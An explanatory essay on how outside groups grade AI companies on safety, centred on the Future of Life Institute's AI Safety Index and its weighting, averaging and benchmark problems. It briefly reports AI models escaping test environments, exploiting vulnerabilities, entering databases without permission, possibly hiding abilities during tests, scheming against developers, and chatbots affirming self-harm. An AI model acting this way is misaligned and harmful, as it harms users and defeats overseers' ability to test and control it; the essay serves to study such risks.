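# Safety ratings of AI companies that combine present harm and catastrophic risk

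## What it means to grade an AI company on safety

A company safety rating is a score or letter grade that an outside organisation gives an AI developer for how it handles the dangers of its own technology. Several nonprofits, a university centre and one independent researcher publish such ratings. Most cover the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, which run products such as ChatGPT. These are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also Meta, xAI and some Chinese and European developers. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), or the Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 edition ranked Anthropic first of nine companies with a C+ and gave three others an F.

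That C+ covers both the harm that Anthropic's products do now and how ready the company is for a disaster that has not happened. These are rather different things, and it is debatable whether one grade can sensibly cover both.

### Rating a company, testing a model

A model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for a model, with a rule for marking the answers. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, for instance, covers fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour, among other things. The result applies to one version of one model, and anyone with access to that version can in principle rerun the test.

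Company ratings include benchmark results but rest mostly on other evidence. Raters compare companies on items of evidence called indicators, and only four of the 37 indicators in the Index are benchmark results. Others include how the company protects staff who report a danger, whether its legal structure allows safety to override profit, what access outside experts get to a model before release, and what the company has done when its product hurt someone.

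A good benchmark score is not enough to grade a company on safety. A model may refuse every dangerous request in the test set while its maker has no procedure for delaying the next model if the tests come out badly. A company can also have a well-written policy and still release a chatbot that a persistent user with no expertise can talk into answering dangerous requests. But assessing the whole company is harder to do reliably, because much of the evidence comes from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

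The reasons for grading companies anyway mostly concern incentives. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that firms which want to look responsible may improve after a poor grade, especially if the grade is public and people regard it as legitimate. It also argues that grading would give regulators practice they will need, since they may one day have to judge companies' safety plans. Most people cannot assess the technical documents themselves, which leaves room for safety-washing, or presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence supports.

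### Present harm and catastrophic risk

Present harm is damage that AI products already cause or allegedly cause. For example, plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say followed conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or affirmed self-harm.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible damage. The usual example is an attacker using an AI model to help make and release a biological weapon.

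Two raters can both say "catastrophic risk" and have quite different events in mind. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold for "very large" harm at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and called it somewhat arbitrary. California's frontier AI law, usually known as SB 53, sets a much lower threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

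Present harm produces incidents that a rater can count, but the counts are a rough measure of safety. A lawsuit is an allegation until a court rules on it, and a firm with a billion users will attract more complaints than a firm with a million, even if its product is safer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Despite these limits, people who disagree about a company can at least argue over the same incidents.

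Raters judge how a company handles catastrophic risk by how well it has prepared. They examine whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it has promised to do if it finds them, what safeguards it has ready, and who inside the company has the authority to stop a release. They can't rank companies by the number of pandemics their models have caused, because that number is zero for all of them. A company could have a zero because it was careful, because it was lucky, or because its models are too weak to cause a pandemic.

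*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why waiting for a better accident record would be a poor plan. Older high-risk industries learned safety gradually from their accidents, but some AI harms could be global or irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from the first one. Abilities may also improve faster than safeguards, and a capable model might hide its abilities during a test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site of discussions linked to the AI Action Summit, reports the same worry about thin data on past incidents. It also reports a fair objection, that the nuclear industry was still new when people there began to discuss risk thresholds. Risk can still be estimated with few accidents, but the estimate has to rest on tests and reasoning about how an accident could unfold,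 which are harder to defend than a count of past accidents.

The gap between the two kinds of evidence has narrowed recently. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, notes that AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without permission, which had been hypothetical not long before. The Governor of California's announcement that month, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their testing environments. These incidents resemble the near misses that aviation authorities study. Raters can count them when assessing catastrophic risk, though they are not the catastrophes that raters most want to know about.

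### From evidence to a grade

Raters follow much the same steps whatever they set out to measure. They choose indicators, gather evidence on each company, score it, weight the scores, combine them and attach a label.

The choice of indicators probably affects grades more than any later step, since a company cannot lose marks for something that no indicator covers. Raters usually sort their indicators into domains, each of which receives one grade. The Index has six domains, including "Governance & Accountability" and "Current Harms". SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit that employs most of the team behind the Stelling study, uses 65 criteria under four headings.

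The ratings differ just as much in the evidence they use. For the Index, staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. SaferAI's researchers read only the companies' published plans. A panel of experts scores the Index using their judgement, while SaferAI's researchers mark each plan criterion by criterion.

A weight is the share of the overall score that a domain or criterion contributes. Choosing weights is unavoidable, because treating everything equally is also a choice. Alaga and colleagues did not weight the seven criteria in their rubric, and listed this as a limitation because they considered the criteria unlikely to matter equally. Graders usually average the scores and report the result as a letter or a percentage.

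An invented company shows what can go wrong. Quillon makes a chatbot that almost never hurts anyone, and it has no plan at all for models that could help someone build a weapon. On the American school scale, where 4 is an A and 0 an F, Quillon scores 4 on present harm and 0 on catastrophic risk. With equal weights its overall score is

(4 + 0) / 2 = 2,

which is a C. A rival that scores 2 on both also gets a C. Anyone who sees only the letter cannot tell the two apart, although Quillon needs a plan for catastrophe and its rival needs to improve everywhere. The good score has paid for the bad one, a property of averages that goes by the name of compensation.

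The same conduct can also earn different grades depending on how a rater weights present harm and catastrophic risk. If present harm has weight *w* and catastrophic risk has the remaining 1 − *w*, Quillon's score is 4*w* + 0(1 − *w*), or 4*w*. A rater who gives present harm three quarters of the weight would score Quillon at 3, a B, while one who gives it a quarter would score Quillon at 1, a D.

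### Safety frameworks

To judge preparation, raters need something in writing. The main document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a framework should cover four things: how the company looks for risks, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use, and who makes the decisions and checks them. The core is an if-then rule. Suppose a company tests whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. If the model's result passes a set threshold, the company's safeguards must meet a required standard, such as blocking nearly every attempt to obtain that help. If they fall short, the company should stop developing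 or deploying the model until they meet the standard. A promise to do this is called a pause commitment.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

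Not all signatories complied. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The six missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

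Legislators have since built on these documents. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to meet them. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework and must notify the EU's AI Office of it, according to the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office gained its power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

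California went further and made the framework compulsory for the largest developers. Under SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, a company must write, publish and comply with a framework if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

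SB 53 lets each company decide much of what its safety framework contains. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so one that promises little has few commitments it could be fined for breaking. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, but these are not yet law. For now, companies' promises are compared mostly by outside raters. The frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risk, so raters need other sources to judge how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

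### The main scorecards

Five scorecards come up most often. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, rates products more than companies, but its ratings are the closest to a scorecard for present harm alone. The Index is the only one of the five that grades companies on both present harm and catastrophic risk and combines the results. On 2 December 2026, the Institute's home page still showed the Index's fourth edition, from July 2026.

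| Began | Scorecard | Publisher | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | How much companies disclose about their models; neither target directly |
| November 2023 | AI ratings | Common Sense Media | Present harm, especially to children |
| April 2024 | AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher | Catastrophic risk |
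| October 2024 | SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | Catastrophic risk, from written frameworks only |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Present harm and catastrophic risk together |

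## How the Future of Life Institute builds its overall grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute choose the companies, indicators and evidence for the Index, and outside experts volunteer their time to assign the grades. The overall grade is an average of averages, which is simple to calculate, but it is harder to know what goes into it.

### Companies, indicators and evidence

To choose companies for the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute began with the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. It also considered whether each company was still investing in the most capable models, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The nine companies it chose were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek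 and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research.

Reviewers grade each company on whole domains, and nobody scores the 37 indicators individually. The indicators are headings under which staff set out facts about each company. Under "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", for instance, reviewers can read whether outsiders have checked each company's tests.

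| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers read about |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the written framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
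| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

In the July 2025 edition of its Index, the Future of Life Institute says it picks indicators that separate one company from another, concern what companies have done more than what they have promised, and have enough public evidence. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so the Index has no indicator for that spending. It is one of the more important things to know about a developer, because a thief who copies those files could run the model without the company's safeguards.

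To fill some of the gaps, staff emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing. Others covered outside testing, the company's own use of models before release, and its safety teams. A new section covered ties between companies and their outside evaluators, including payments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions.

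Future of Life Institute staff put the survey answers and public evidence into grading sheets, which take up about 85 pages of the report. The sheets also summarise relevant rules from the EU, China and three American states. Reviewers may use these summaries as background, but the Institute does not use compliance with the rules as a marking scheme. The sheets describe particular models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and sometimes cover different models from the same company in different sections. For DeepSeek, they describe V4 under Risk Assessment and the older V3.2 under Information Sharing.

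The Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling a company that does little from one that discloses little. This matters most for the lowest-ranked companies. Four companies got an F for Risk Assessment because reviewers had almost nothing to assess, but those companies may have run tests without publishing the results. An outsider can reasonably mark them down for that, but the F then partly reflects how little they disclosed.

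### Two rounds of averaging

Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for evidence. Each reviewer graded companies only in the domains they had expertise in. The sheets included grading scales with absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A, or all nine an F.

The letters convert to numbers on the American scale, with 4.3 for an A+. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades. If four reviewers gave a company C, B-, B- and B for Current Harms, its domain score would be

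(2.0 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0) / 4 = 2.6.

The overall score is then the plain average of the six domains:

overall = (Risk Assessment + Current Harms + Safety Frameworks + Existential Safety + Governance + Information Sharing) / 6.

These are the grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
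|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
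| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

For all nine companies, averaging the letter grades in this table gives a lower overall score than the published one. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, while its published score is 2.66. The gap arises because the Institute averages the exact domain scores but prints only their letters, which it evidently rounds down. Mistral's overall score of 0.33, for example, is possible only if at least one of its five Fs stands for a score above zero.

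The published scores are consistent with equal weighting, but readers can't reproduce them exactly. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute printed exact scores for one domain, Risk Assessment, where Anthropic had 2.5 and OpenAI 2.2. It could easily do the same for every domain, which would let readers check the calculation.

### One sixth for present harm

The six domains have equal nominal weights of one sixth, or 16.7%, so Current Harms counts as much as Existential Safety. A company that improves by a full letter grade in either domain gains 0.17 points overall.

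Present harm may count for less than catastrophic risk in the Index's overall grade. Current Harms is the only domain mainly about present harm, while Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety are mainly about catastrophic risk and together make up half the grade. Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing cover both and make up another third. Present harm accounts for between 17% and 50% of the grade, depending on how much of that third is assigned to it.

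The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. Of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, three directly concern extreme risks: whether company leaders discuss them publicly, whether the company signed the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, and whether it endorsed a statement against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A fourth, on reporting serious incidents, is defined largely by events such as large-scale misuse and models that scheme against their developers. None of the 14 indicators in the two mixed domains is about present harm alone. This is unsurprising given the Institute's focus on large-scale risks, but a reader who sees "Current Harms" listed beside "Existential Safety" might well expect a more even split.

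Several indicators resist sorting:

- **Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning is extra training, which users can exploit to strip out a model's refusals. The stripped model might then produce sexual deepfakes or help with a weapon.
- **Military use.** AI that helps to select targets can contribute to deaths now, while giving AI more control over weapons could lead to something much worse.
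- **Major safety incidents.** This indicator includes potential harm as well as actual harm. Alibaba Cloud's entry concerns an AI agent that acted without permission, which has more to do with loss of control than with, say, a chatbot that encourages self-harm.
- **Bug bounties and whistleblowing.** An outsider paid to find flaws, or an employee with a complaint, might uncover a privacy leak or a dangerous ability that the company had hidden.

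One could move any of these and change the shares a little. Moving them would not make present harm the larger part.

The Future of Life Institute also concedes that its Current Harms domain covers less than the name suggests. The domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, which the Institute thinks probably understate the damage. It says it has not managed to compare effects on education, users' independence of mind or the environment.

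The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. If reviewers weighted them equally, each indicator in Existential Safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each one in Information Sharing for 1/60. The Institute added two indicators to Current Harms in July 2026, but the domain still counted for one sixth of the overall score, so that sixth was divided among nine indicators instead of seven.

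### What reviewer discretion hides

The Institute lets reviewers set these weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. There is a good argument for this in Meta's case. Two of the four governance indicators concern a company's written whistleblowing policy, so a fixed formula would have kept giving Meta credit for its policy, which looked reasonable. Reviewers marked Meta down anyway because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company.

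Because the weighting is flexible, two reviewers can read the same page, disagree about what matters, and give different grades without either making a mistake. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute admitted that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". A year later it described an inherent tension between expert discretion and consistency across panellists and domains.

The reviewers' comments show some of this tension. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. The tension is even clearer for military use. That indicator applies to all nine companies, but the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

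How far the panel disagrees overall is impossible to say, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain. If all four give a C+, the result is a C+. If two give an A and two give a D-, the average is

(4.0 + 4.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = 2.35,

which is also a C+. In one case the experts agree that the company is mediocre. In the other they can't agree whether it is excellent or nearly failing, and a reader would surely want to know that.

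Confidentiality probably helps reviewers be frank, since academics in this field may want model access or funding from the companies they grade. But the Institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

Without the spread of reviewers' grades, small gaps between overall scores mean little. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by about 0.01 points. If one of four reviewers raised a company's grade in one domain from D to D+, its overall score would rise by 0.0125 (0.3 points divided by four reviewers and six domains), which could be enough to swap the two. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is much more secure, because even if one of four reviewers changed a domain grade from A to F, the overall score would move by only 0.17.

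Grades in different domains are also harder to compare than they look, because reviewers do not all grade the same domains. A stricter group in one domain will lower every company's grade there. This may explain part of the gap between Existential Safety and the other domains, but I doubt it explains most of it, because reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies.

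### The Institute's own survey and statement

Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern the Institute's own activities. They record whether a company answered the Index survey and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter from October 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

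The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend because the Institute publishes the replies in full, so the public learns something from each company that answers. Answering can also hurt a company. OpenAI's entry on incident reporting cites its survey answer that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. But a company that doesn't answer misses the credit for replying and can also be hurt in other domains, where reviewers have less evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used the survey to share details of their whistleblowing policies.

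The statement is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing, because the Future of Life Institute is giving companies credit for supporting its own campaign. In the indicator's definition, the Institute describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and does not mention its own role. But in the same report's entry on Z.ai, staff call it "the FLI's superintelligence statement". The Institute's website also lists the statement among its projects, on the same page as the press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

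The institute reasons that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. The results offer little support for that. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only one of the nine companies' leaders to sign, yet Z.ai has no published safety framework and got an F for Existential Safety. A few employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also signed. A company could also take catastrophic risk seriously but think a ban is the wrong response.

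The effect on the grades is small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one indicator would add 4/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Doing so on both would add 0.13 points, far too little to close the gaps between the top three companies. It could matter for Z.ai, which did both, and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither and finished 0.01 points behind. However, both companies received a D for Information Sharing, so reviewers may have given the two indicators very little weight.

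The Institute also campaigns for AI regulation while grading companies on their stance towards it. Its recent projects include Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, warning in the July 2026 release that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The panel has similar overlaps. The grading sheets list company leaders who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which David Krueger, one of the reviewers, initiated.

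The Index is an assessment by people with a position. That doesn't make the grades wrong, since lobbying against safety laws is relevant to how a company handles risk, and people who have worked on a subject for years usually have opinions about it. But the Institute should disclose its position in the definition of any indicator based on its own work.

### Comparing the four editions

The first edition appeared in December 2024. It covered six companies, and Anthropic came top with a C, as the United Nations University reported. Seven experts graded it across six domains much like the present ones. The Institute has since published three more editions:

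| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Survey replies | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
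| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time. That is true of the last two editions, which share 35 indicators. It made larger changes between July and December 2025, when it moved lobbying from the governance domain to Information Sharing, which grew from six indicators to ten. For safety frameworks, the Institute imported SaferAI's assessment in July 2025, but in July 2026 it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence and left the scoring to its own panel.

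The panel has changed with every edition, though four people, Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, appear to have served on all four editions. With so few reviewers, one replacement can change the scores. If one of seven reviewers grades a full letter lower than the others, and someone who agrees with the majority takes that seat, every company's score rises by 0.14 points even if its practices stay the same. Anthropic's score has moved by only 0.03 in a year, which is best read as no measurable change.

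DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. The company may have changed, but the Future of Life Institute also changed its method. In July 2025 the institute warned that its approach was "rather Western-centric" and might disadvantage Chinese firms, which face more regulation and have less reason to publish voluntary policies. By December it had added an explanation of Chinese rules, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had joined the panel. Z.ai's score also rose sharply in that edition. Both companies' scores fell in July 2026, although Zeng and the explanation remained, so these changes in method cannot fully explain the scores.

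Changes in rank need similar care. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 results, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other. Meta later rose from sixth to fourth by gaining 0.22 points. xAI's drop from fourth to seventh is better evidence of a real decline because the company lost 0.52 points, but it had also stopped answering the survey.

Current Harms is the hardest domain to follow over time. OpenAI's grade in this domain fell from a B to a C- between July and December 2025. Cumming attributed the general fall in Current Harms scores largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. But in the same period, the Institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. The Index also had no separate indicator for incidents until July 2026, so reviewers had apparently been marking companies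 down for them without one.

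## Present harm in the index: benchmarks, incidents and military use

The Current Harms domain has nine indicators, four of which are suites of benchmark tests. Three others describe how a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, labels AI-made content and handles users' data. The last two, which the Future of Life Institute added most recently, record serious incidents and the company's work for armed forces.

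Only the benchmark suites produce scores, and the scores match the grades rather loosely:

| Company | Model tested | Grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
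| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D- | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The first three suites run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The dashboard runs from 0 to 100, and lower is safer.

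### What the benchmarks test

When Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM Safety in November 2024, it complained in the launch post (*HELM Safety*, 2024) that the wider research community could not corroborate the private safety evaluations that groups such as METR had run for Anthropic and OpenAI.

HELM Safety combines five tests. Three of them, described in Stanford AIMS's catalogue, are sets of prompts that a model should handle safely. *HarmBench* has 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests about self-harm, violence and illegal activity. *Anthropic Red Team* has 995 hostile prompts from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave. *XSTest*, also in the catalogue, mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, so a model loses marks for refusing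 too much as well as too little. *BBQ*, a multiple-choice test of social bias, presents each question twice, once with too little information to answer it and once with the fact that settles it. A model that answers the first version with a stereotype gets it wrong.

Stanford AIMS marks all five tests as saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the tests barely distinguish between them. One of the Index's reviewers similarly complained that passing such benchmarks amounts to "basic functionality".

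AIR-Bench, also on a Stanford leaderboard, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of prompts that the model properly refuses. Since every prompt breaks some rule, a model would get full marks even if it were useless because it refused all requests, including harmless ones.

TrustLLM averages scores for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Seven of the eight companies with results scored between 0.57 and 0.62, so the average does little more than separate Mistral from the other seven.

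The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs the dashboard. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its six tests, which the Center runs itself and then averages:

- Agent Red Teaming tests how easily attackers can get round an AI agent's safeguards.
- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test consists of hazardous questions about laboratory work with viruses.
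- A calibration test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, measures overconfidence.
- MASK tests whether pressure can make a model lie.
- Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm look for deception and deliberate cruelty in text-based games.

### A bioweapons test inside Current Harms

The virology test is relevant to the usual example of catastrophic risk, an attacker using AI to help make a biological weapon. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the full test as 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, developed with help from 57 expert virologists. Several leading models outscored most virologists on it. For the refusal set, experts picked the questions that a model should decline because the answers could be misused.

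The scores make sense only as the percentage of these hazardous questions that a model answers, because the dashboard treats lower scores as safer. The Future of Life Institute, however, defines the score as the rate at which a model refuses them. On the first reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly all of the questions, with a score of 99.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3, Grok 4.3 scored 43.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 84. All the others scored above 98.

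One test out of six has a large effect when the scores are that far apart:

| Company | Dashboard average | Average without virology |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| OpenAI | 42.3 | 33.9 |
| xAI | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| Z.ai | 54.5 | 45.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 57.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| Mistral | 69.3 | 63.1 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI almost disappears, and Z.ai moves ahead of xAI. A reviewer who treated the dashboard as evidence of present harm would have credited Anthropic largely for its caution about bioweapons.

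The virology test is the clearest example of a present-harm benchmark that also covers catastrophic risk. HarmBench includes chemical and biological requests, and AIR-Bench includes cyberattacks. Tests of lying under pressure and scheming in games are arguably more relevant to losing control of future systems than to anyone using a chatbot this year. So although the Index formally gives present harm a sixth of the overall grade, a fair amount of that sixth reflects catastrophic risk.

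### Fine-tuning, watermarks and privacy

The fine-tuning indicator depends mostly on whether a company publishes its model weights. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their most capable models, and nothing stops users from removing the safeguards by fine-tuning. The other six companies keep the weights of their best models private, although most have released the weights of weaker models.

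Publishing weights counts in a company's favour under the privacy indicator, because people who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to anyone. DeepSeek can gain marks for this decision here and lose marks for it elsewhere in the index, though both judgements are reasonable.

The companies differ little on the rest of the privacy indicator, since all nine train on ordinary users' conversations by default. Anthropic was an exception until August 2025, when it stopped asking permission and began training on conversations unless users opt out. OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt at least some business customers. Alibaba offers no way to opt out.

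Watermarks are hidden or visible marks that identify AI-made content. Google DeepMind has the strongest entry because its SynthID system marks both text and images, though only approved users can access the detection tool. OpenAI has developed a text watermark but not released it, and the data it attaches to its images can be removed. Institute staff found no text watermark at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. The three Chinese companies get a "yes" because a national standard requires labels, which is better evidence of a legal duty than of what each company's products do.

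These indicators seem to have had little influence. The Institute's summary of reviewers' comments on Current Harms mentions none of them.

### Why xAI failed and Google DeepMind did not

On the published averages, xAI and Google DeepMind tie on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and xAI scores about ten points safer on the dashboard. Yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI got an F. Mistakes in Google DeepMind's figures explain part of this discrepancy.

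On HELM Safety, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of zero on BBQ. Its average over the five tests should therefore be

(0.87 + 0.93 + 0.00 + 0.94 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.70.

The published 0.87 can be reproduced only by leaving out BBQ and dividing by four. xAI's 0.87 includes its weak BBQ score of 0.63 and would be about 0.94 without it, so the two companies tie only because their averages cover different tests.

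The zero is almost certainly the result of a failed run. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so random guessing would get about a third right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), the sheet for the previous edition. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, the model in between, in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. Their project page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, gives it an average of 88% on standard safety tests that include BBQ.

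Other companies' BBQ results also look doubtful. Grok fell from 0.94 to 0.63 between editions and DeepSeek from 0.97 to 0.49, while Mistral's 0.14 is well below chance. It seems more likely that the marking software could not read the format of many answers than that these models became much more prejudiced within a few months.

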